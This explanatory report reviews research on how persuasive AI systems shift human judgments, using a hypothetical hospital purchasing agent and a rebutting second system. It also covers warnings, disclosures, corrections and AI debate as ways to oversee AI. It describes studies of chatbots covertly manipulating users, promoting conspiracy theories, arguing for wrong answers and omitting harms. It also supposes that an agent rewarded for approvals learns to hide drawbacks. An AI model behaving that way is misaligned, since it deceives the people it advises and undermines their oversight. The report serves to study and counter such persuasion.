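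The extra claims were less reliable. Across all models, 81% of claims were accurate, but GPT-4o's share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. Yet the false claims don't seem to explain why people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Lying may therefore not make a misleading agent more persuasive.

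But telling a model to use facts and evidence doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people. They measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect slightly, from 17 to 20 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. The researchers detected no relationship between how far people moved and how heavily a conversation relied on named sources and numbers.

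People changed their minds less in conversations where the model admitted uncertainty or trade-offs. This is only a correlation, and models may hedge more with people who resist them. But it fits the finding that unanswered objections weaken a message. If mentioning drawbacks also makes people less likely to approve an agent's recommendations, rewarding the agent for approvals could teach it to stop mentioning them.

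### Conversation and tailoring

In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 9. The gap was similar for GPT-4.5. A manager who asks the agent follow-up questions may therefore end up more convinced than one who only reads its recommendation, unless she asks about what the recommendation left out.

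Tailoring the argument to the listener added little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models people's initial opinions and reasons, and sometimes details such as their age and politics. On average this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two results on tailoring are compatible, since only a very large study could detect a gain of 0.4 points. The results on conversation are harder to reconcile, but the larger experiments give a more precise estimate.

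These findings make it less likely that an agent could gain much by learning which objections to raise with which managers. But an agent that has worked with one manager for a year would have much more information about her than a short questionnaire provides.

### Human experts and AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they were trying to persuade were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

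The table shows the effects on a 0–100 scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

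Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point over their earlier results, which could be due to chance.

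Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed worked better. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Before these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could deliver, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The coached debaters were as persuasive as a slowed-down AI that made 12 claims, so each of their claims was apparently more persuasive. But they could not make enough claims to match the AI at full speed.

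People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had made things up (*r* = 0.05).

A final experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI therefore affected behaviour as well as ratings on a scale, although a few pence is a much smaller stake than a five-year contract.

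### What this means for a human rebuttal

In these experiments, each person heard from either a human or an AI, so nobody heard a human answer an AI. The effects still allow a rough estimate. Suppose an AI's case moves the manager up by 12.9 points, the average implied by the table, and a human then argues the other side and moves her down by the human average. If the two effects simply cancel, the residual influence after an elite debater's rebuttal is

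$$\frac{12.9 - 8.3}{12.9} \approx 0.36$$

After a rebuttal by an ordinary online worker, the share of the AI's persuasive effect that remains is (12.9 − 4.7)/12.9, or about 0.64. A rebuttal by a second AI of equal strength would reduce that share to zero.

A hospital colleague could be more persuasive than this estimate suggests. The human persuaders had to compose every message during the conversation and could not paste in text, whereas the colleague could spend an afternoon writing one page. People also changed their views more in the 2025 experiments when they started out disagreeing with the model, so a manager who has just come to favour the supplier may shift further in response to the colleague. Most importantly, the debaters argued about policies on which reasonable people differ, whereas the colleague might have evidence, such as a recall notice for a dosing fault, that could outweigh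 dozens of claims about price and delivery.

But the colleague would first have to find the recall notice. The experiments measured how well people argue when they already know what they want to argue and have had time to research it. A colleague with a few hours to search several thousand pages of files may miss the notice, while a second AI could search every page.

The hospital should also be careful about letting the agent reply. If the colleague makes two good points and the agent responds with 30 claims, the AI regains its advantage in volume, and nobody has time to check them all. The result with the slowed-down AI suggests giving both sides the same limit, such as one page each. A short limit forces the agent to leave more out, but that matters less when the colleague can use their own page to add the most important point it omitted.

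### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments can't show how often a persuasive AI makes people's judgments worse. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions instead. People answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. This was in effect a consultancy, except that participants knew only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful.

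| Adviser | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore added 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and took away 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. If it argues for the right answer with probability *p*, people do better with it than without it only if

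$$12.2\,p > 15.1\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or } p > 0.55$$

The two effects were equal for the paid humans, at 7.8 points each, so the threshold is one half. A more persuasive adviser therefore helps more when it is right and does more harm when it is wrong. This applies to both the second system and the purchasing agent.

People became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans, but this gap shrank by about one point per question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Among people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, the share who followed its advice then fell from 72.6% to 60.5%.

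That kind of learning depends on recognising bad advice. Quiz-takers sometimes already knew the right answer, but a manager who has never heard of the recall will find nothing wrong with the recommendation. If the pumps work well for a year, her trust in the agent will probably grow.

### Which model is arguing

In their later experiment, Chen and colleagues compared four leading models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (19 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (16), Gemini 3 (15) and Grok 4 (12). The order was the same for both issues they tested, immigration and the minimum wage. In an earlier experiment, similar models were also more persuasive than a real campaign advertisement about immigration (20 points compared with 14).

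Companies have since released stronger models, so this ranking is out of date, but differences in persuasiveness still matter for a rebuttal. If a hospital ran the purchasing agent on the most persuasive model and the second system on the least persuasive one, the rebuttal would start at a disadvantage. The hospital could run both on the same model, though two copies may overlook the same things.

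How much a model persuades people also depends on the topic. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the US, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia (2025), the effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But in the journal's peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, reviewers of an earlier draft described shifts of only 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale in the US presidential election. People have firm views about Donald Trump, so the hospital manager's opinion of an unfamiliar supplier should be easier to change, for the agent and for whoever answers it.

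### How long the effects last

A month after the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers contacted people again after 5 to 10 months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

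The framing's effect fades over time, but this does little to protect the manager, because she signs the contract while the effect is near its peak. Decisions that can wait may be worth postponing, since a month's delay might remove more than half of the effect. But the rebuttal's effect would fade too, so she would need to reread both messages before deciding.

### Effects in everyday use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic with a stranger or a chatbot, usually for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla that tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for everyday tasks for four weeks before the experiment began.

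For the next eight weeks, some of these people used a version of the assistant that argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could argue this way at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

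Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the share of people taking the chatbot's side would shift by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 with the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be chance. The larger effect is close to those in the earlier experiments, at 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

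The covert version had little effect partly because it rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged users to talk about the economy. This explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among people who did receive the argument. The passages about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

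Timing may have mattered as well. Among people who, within 24 hours of the final survey, had a conversation that could have turned to basic income, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign people to this group at random and made the comparison after seeing the results.

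### A one-sided assistant against a balanced one

Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to the supplier case. In the third week, before the main experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, they instructed the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, avoid volunteering any harms, and look for sources that supported its case. For the other half, they instructed it to give roughly equal weight to benefits and harms.

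This comparison is close to the both-sides benchmark. The difference between the two groups was 0.168 standard deviations. It fell to 0.101 after three weeks and to about 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers had not registered this test in advance. Also, a balanced account isn't always the most accurate one, as the work on false balance showed.

The effect appeared mainly on questions about harm. People who had used the one-sided version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and a smaller difference was still detectable eight weeks later. They apparently drew a conclusion from what the chatbot left out. Velez and colleagues did not test whether a reply describing the missing harms would have removed the effect.

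### Which figure fits an overseer

The figure of 0.034 fits an assistant that drops occasional hints about a supplier while helping a manager with other work, but not an agent whose recommendation she has to approve or reject. She will always see the agent's argument for its recommendation, which is entirely about the decision she has to make, and she will probably decide soon after reading it. The open conversation had ten times the effect under those conditions.

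The 0.36 figure measures the effect of a one-sided case compared with no case at all, so it includes whatever people were right to learn from the case. The 0.168 figure is a better estimate of the error that one-sidedness causes, though it comes from a single topic. For the hospital manager, it could be too low because she knows less about infusion pumps than most people know about social media, or too high because she is accountable for the contract and may read more carefully than a paid participant.

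To see what these figures could mean for decisions, suppose in an invented example that managers' ratings of proposals follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and that managers approve anything they rate at 60 or more. Without any framing, they approve 31% of proposals. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations raises this to 32%, a shift of 0.168 raises it to 37%, and a shift of 0.36 raises it to 44%. The two larger shifts, which apply to managers who must read the agent's case, add 6 to 13 approvals per 100 proposals before anyone offers a rebuttal.

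## Experiments on countering a persuasive AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion don't include a reply to the model's argument. A smaller group, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, tests whether labels, warnings, disclosures or a reply can weaken the model's influence. A reply is closest to what the second system does in the supplier case, but few researchers have tested one.

### A persuasive model followed by an opposing one

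*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether a rebuttal can undo an AI's one-sided framing. Across four studies, the researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory.

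For ethical reasons, everyone who heard the case for a theory then got a correction. They first read that the AI might have given them false or fabricated information. Then they chatted with another model, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions and rebutted each false claim. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second. The table gives average changes from the starting point in the first two studies.

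| Model | After the case for the theory | After the correction | Separate group: after the case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

Residual influence, measured from people's starting point, was about −0.4 in the first study and −0.3 in the second, so on average people ended up believing the theories less than they had at the start. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so this drop usually moved people closer to the truth.

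The correction looks less complete when compared with the last column, where people who heard only the case against a theory ended 6 to 10 points lower than people who heard the case for it and then the correction. Part of the first conversation's effect may therefore have survived. This comparison is rough, because the correcting model answered only the false claims in the transcript, while the model in the last column argued the whole case against the theory. The studies did not include a both-sides benchmark, which would settle the question.

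In the fourth study, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories and lowered belief. The correction again reversed the effect, even though it always came from GPT-4o, an older model. A hospital's second system may therefore not need to be as capable as the purchasing agent.

However, the correcting model had advantages that the second system might lack. It had the persuader's instructions, responded immediately after the persuader, and faced no further reply. Participants had also just read that the first AI might have misled them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that notice from that of the arguments.

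The correction also had false claims to rebut, and the second system would have none. In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its case for the theories fell to 6%, from 23% in the second study. In about 15% of conversations the model no longer argued for the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14 points. Overall, belief still rose by 4.6 points. Even in the first two studies, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with true claims "paltering" and warn that it may be especially hard to counter. The second system would have to mention the omitted recall, and their experiments did not test that kind of reply.

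Two smaller experiments also included an opponent to the persuader. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing platform talked to two AI agents at once. One tried to persuade them, and the second could respond with counterarguments. People changed their attitudes less when the second agent stayed unpersuaded. This suggests that visible disagreement reduces persuasion, though the second agent replied during the persuasion, not after it.

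Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students discuss economic growth and the environment with a chatbot and then with a person who disagreed with them. Of the students whose chatbot opposed their view, 59% changed their stance, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot gave both sides. But the researchers measured this change before and after the chatbot conversation, so it doesn't show how much the person's disagreement undid. The person also kept talking until the two agreed, so the final position is uninformative. Students whose chatbot had agreed with them used more agreeable language with the person, so the one-sided support did not seem to make them more combative.

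### Before, after and both

In the trickle-down economics experiments mentioned earlier, Spearing and colleagues compared countermeasures given before and after a one-sided article. In the first experiment, 603 Americans read either a 529-word ChatGPT article arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone or an unrelated article about a radio host. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements about the policy.

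Before reading the article, some people read a 174-word passage explaining that AI text can reflect human biases and contain false claims. Others saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The passage lowered people's trust in AI text in general, but neither it nor the disclaimer detectably reduced the article's influence. A passage praising AI did not increase that influence either, and naming ChatGPT rather than a human in the byline made no reliable difference.

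The second experiment, with 620 people, added a debunking. The new article contained fabricated experts and statistics so that there was something to debunk. The 77-word debunking said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. It also listed common criticisms of the policy. Some people read a longer passage about AI's flaws before the article, some read the debunking after it, and some read both.

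Spearing and colleagues report test statistics from which we can estimate residual influence. When groups are about the same size, the square root of the *F* statistic for a comparison is proportional to the difference between the two averages. Comparing the debunked readers with the control group gave *F* = 12.05, and comparing readers who had no protection with the control group gave 37.51. The share of the effect that remained after debunking is therefore

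$$\sqrt{\frac{12.05}{37.51}} \approx 0.57$$

The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| Protection | Residual influence, experiment 1 | Residual influence, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer after the article | 0.90 | – |
| Passage on AI's flaws before the article | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Debunking after the article | – | 0.57 |
| Passage before and debunking after | – | 0.24 |

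In the second experiment, the debunking had a statistically significant standardised effect of 0.36, while the advance passage had a non-significant effect of 0.25. But the two effects did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that replying afterwards works better than warning beforehand. Only the combination brought people to a level that was not significantly different from the control group's. This is weak evidence that none of the persuasive effect remained, since a quarter of it could easily go undetected in groups of about 100.

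Spearing and colleagues suggest that the advance passage made people suspicious without giving them the knowledge to find the flaws, which the debunking then supplied. Adding the two separate effects together explains the result about as well. The passage alone removed 30% of the article's effect and the debunking alone removed 43%, for a total of 73%, compared with 76% for the combination.

The debunking probably left so much of the effect in place because it was short and general. It did not answer all seven misleading arguments, whereas the correcting model in the conspiracy studies answered each false claim and could respond to the reader. A hospital's second system should quote the agent's reasons and answer each one, instead of stating that the recommendation is unbalanced.

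Discrediting the source after people have read the claim can also work. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 people fictional news reports, such as one in which a researcher recommends a blood-pressure drug for menopause symptoms. A gynaecologist then said that the claim was false, that the researcher had failed to disclose funding from the drug's maker, or both. Revealing the funding reduced reliance on the claim, correcting the claim reduced it more, and doing both reduced it most. The gynaecologist gave a specific motive for one claim, while the passages about AI described flaws in a whole technology. The second system could tell the manager about the recall and also that the purchasing agent's training rewarded savings.

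### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether a label disclosing this protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for one side and was instructed to hide that goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but one group saw no label, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw that label along with the chatbot's instructions.

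Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label failed because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions gave them new information, and those who read them were more aware of the persuasion attempt, argued back more and rated the chatbot as more manipulative, though they were not detectably angrier. Disclosing the instructions had an estimated protective effect on all 60 issues.

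Even a general warning can have a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy and one on 15 other political questions. Before the conversation, some people read a short warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that models may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced attitude change by 48%. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the model would argue, but this had no detectable further effect.

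The 48% is a rough figure. When the reduction is averaged in points instead of percentages, it is about 2 points on a 100-point scale, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. The two averages differ because they weight the topics differently. The models also usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to move back towards the middle when people answer again, so some of the change was probably not persuasion, and a warning could not have prevented that part.

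The largest reduction came from disclosures during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that secretly pushed them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After its third reply, half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged manipulative replies for this group, and they could click to see the wording, the tactic and the hidden motive. Belief moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a residual influence of about 0.22.

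A hospital could not easily copy this, because the interface read each tactic from a plan that the chatbot generated before replying. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. If the purchasing agent's leaning came from its training, there might be no plan or instruction to disclose.

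### Why these warnings worked better than the passage on AI's flaws

Sample size partly explains why the disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was said to work and the advance passage in the second trickle-down experiment was said not to. Both had a standardised effect of 0.25. An effect of that size is clear with about 500 people in each group, but with about 100 it can easily miss statistical significance, as it did for Spearing and colleagues.

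Sample size is only part of the explanation. In the first trickle-down experiment, the passage removed only about a tenth of the article's influence. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions removed half of a smaller effect, and the tags during conversation removed more than three quarters.

The content of the warning probably accounts for some of this difference. Readers warned about bias and fabrication learn that the text may contain errors, which helps only if they can spot them. If they are warned about intent, they have a reason to expect that something is missing, even if everything they read is true. The longer passage in the second trickle-down experiment mentioned that people with hidden agendas can use AI to produce misleading arguments, and it seemed to work better than the earlier one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results support this explanation more directly, because their experiment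 randomly varied whether people learned about the chatbot's purpose or only that it was an AI.

Conversation may also help a warned person, who can object and ask for the other side, which a reader of an article can't do. Warned people argued back more, and those who read the chatbot's instructions sent slightly more messages than those who saw no label (3.4 on average compared with 3.0). However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation also makes the AI more persuasive. None of these experiments gave the same warning before an article and before a conversation, so the role of format is still a guess.

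Differences in what the researchers measured seem less important than they first appear. Spearing and colleagues call their measure reliance on misinformation, but it included statements close to policy opinions, such as the claim that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society. Orchinik and Rand point out that warnings may still work differently when a conversation is about factual beliefs instead of political attitudes.

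### From opinions to choices

The hospital manager has to decide whether to sign a contract, and warnings have done less to change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive, after secretly designating a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot actively promoted them.

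When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. The drop was not statistically significant. Measured against the 20% expected from random choice, about 86% of the chatbot's effect remained. Despite the labels, many people could not say afterwards which books the chatbot had favoured. The researchers suspect that people did not connect the labels with bias in what the chatbot said, but they did not test this.

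Learning about the promotion afterwards also did little. People chose whether to keep their book or swap it for a dollar, once before and once after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. In the three groups where the chatbot had actively promoted books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from between 30% and 39%.

These readers may have chosen reasonably. A sponsored book can still be enjoyable, and neither the label nor the later explanation gave them a reason to prefer another one. After the explanation, they chose only between the book and a dollar, so the result doesn't show whether they would have picked a different book. A hospital manager who reads only that the agent favours the new supplier is in a similar position, because she still has four good reasons to choose that supplier and none against it.

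Poonsiriwong and colleagues had more success with warnings during a conversation, which reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Yet people who received these warnings did not report noticing more manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged a single manipulative reply. Asking people to write a response to each warning had no detectable added benefit. With only 150 people in five groups, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects, but it gives a hospital no reason to require the manager to respond to each warning in writing.

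Warnings also failed in experiments where people wrote with an AI's help. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write about contested topics with an assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences always favoured one side. The writers' own opinions moved towards the assistant's position. The Transmitter reports that most of them called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards made a difference. According to the abstract of the published version, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the assistant had more influence than similar suggestions shown as plain text.

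One possible reason is that the writers had turned the suggestions into arguments of their own, which also seemed to make false beliefs harder to correct in the 2017 meta-analysis. The debriefing warned them about the assistant's bias but didn't replace the arguments they had just written. The result is therefore evidence against relying on warnings, but little evidence about rebuttal. It also suggests that the manager should read the reply before letting the purchasing agent help her draft the justification for the purchase.

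*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly reports that warning labels changed how people saw a chatbot, but not how much it influenced them. The chatbot took the user's side in a personal matter and treated whatever they had done as justified.

### Warnings that also weaken sound advice

The main objection to warnings is that they may weaken good arguments as much as bad ones. If a warning halves the effect of everything an AI writes, people become harder to mislead, but they also learn less from what the AI gets right.

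DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, show that an AI can become less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources opposed to their own political party, next to a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side.

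Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without the message and by 0.86 with it, so the message reduced a useful correction by 28%. The share of people who completely gave up the misconception fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Transcripts showed that people who had read the message kept paying attention, and that they wrote and argued more. Arguing back, which protects people from a misleading AI, can therefore also make it harder for an accurate AI to correct their misconceptions.

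The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude added 12.2 points to people's accuracy when it was right and took away 15.1 when it was wrong, shows what such discounting could cost. If an adviser with these effects is right nine times out of ten, its average benefit is

$$0.9(12.2) - 0.1(15.1) \approx 9.5 \text{ points}$$

A warning that halves both effects would also halve the benefit, to about 4.7 points. The warning would help only if the adviser were right less than 55% of the time, in which case a hospital should stop using the adviser. Distrusting all advice from a mostly reliable purchasing agent would therefore do more harm than good by this measure, although rare mistakes could justify it if they were expensive enough.

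Disclosing an AI's instructions is more selective than a blanket warning, because it exposes only systems instructed to persuade. But it still doesn't distinguish those systems' sound arguments from their unsound ones. Most experiments on warnings don't test whether a warning helps people make this distinction. Spearing and colleagues used only misleading articles, and Smith and colleagues used only harmful chatbots. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI after their warning, but someone can trust AI as much as before and still discount a good argument in a particular conversation. Orchinik and Rand leave the warning's effect on accurate persuasion to future work.

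The best evidence of discernment comes from the last study by Costello and colleagues, which gave everyone the corrective conversation, including people whose first model had argued against the conspiracy theory. The correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations but preserved the effect of the accurate ones, whereas general distrust would have weakened both. Unlike a warning, a reply that addresses particular claims can therefore correct a misleading account without undermining a sound one, because a sound account contains less to rebut.

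Some of that discernment may have come from the correcting model rather than the participants. The model labelled claims in the transcripts as false and explained why, and people mostly accepted its corrections. The experiment did not include a correcting model that attacked an accurate account, so it can't show whether people would have noticed that the corrections were wrong.

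## Experiments in which people judge a debate between two AIs

In the conspiracy studies, the correcting model told people which claims were false, and they mostly believed it. In an AI debate, neither side has that authority, and the judge must decide which one to believe. Researchers usually choose questions with known answers so they can check whether hearing an opponent makes people more accurate as well as harder to persuade.

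### What the comparison with consultancy measures

Researchers usually have the consultant argue for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant, or never did, would be right half the time. Judges who don't already know the answer can do better only by telling sound one-sided cases from unsound ones. If they do even better in a debate, the opponent must have helped.

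*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which introduced this comparison, doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges could read as much argument from one consultant as from two debaters. Debate's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from giving judges more to read.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The main difference, which matters a lot, is that a real model is probably right much more than half the time.

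### Evidence the judge cannot see

In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for opposing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions in debates of one or two turns. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that these debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Results improved in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the questions were about science fiction stories, and the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. When the debaters were human, many of them from a university debate team, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no detectable difference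 between them. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at defending wrong answers.

The judges' mistakes show that an opponent is useful for bringing out evidence the other side hides. In 52% of the wrong judgments after a human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. The hospital manager has the same problem with the recall. But in 46% of the wrong judgments after a human debate, the debater with the right answer had not used important evidence from the story. A second system that searches the files badly could also leave out evidence the manager needs.

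Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from debate between AIs. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of the debater's argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

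Khan and colleagues also tested AIs of varying persuasiveness on AI judges. The judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. If this also holds for people, a very persuasive purchasing agent poses less risk to a hospital when the second system is equally persuasive.

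The result depended on evidence the judges could check. When the debaters could argue but not quote, the AI judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The judges were more accurate when they read only quotes than when they also read arguments. So the recall notice itself may help the manager more than the second system's commentary on it.

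Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges, on nine sets of questions, to test how much the hidden text matters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But compared with a judge that answered alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. It helped little or not at all on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Judges that could read the text themselves did better than judges that heard a debate about it.

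This suggests that debate works largely by giving the judge facts they lack. If so, it would probably help more in the supplier case, where the manager has not read the files, than in a decision where she already has all the facts and the two systems disagree only about how to weigh them.

### Judges who already had a view

Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people already have opinions, COVID-19, rather than an unfamiliar story. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to mark specific claims as true or false, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, and had scientific sources to cite. Judges answered before and after three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions. The table shows how often they were right, based on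 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The most worrying cases for oversight are the 140 consultancies in which the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. In those cases, 50.7% of judges changed their minds. When the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% did, so consultants were clearly more convincing when they were right.

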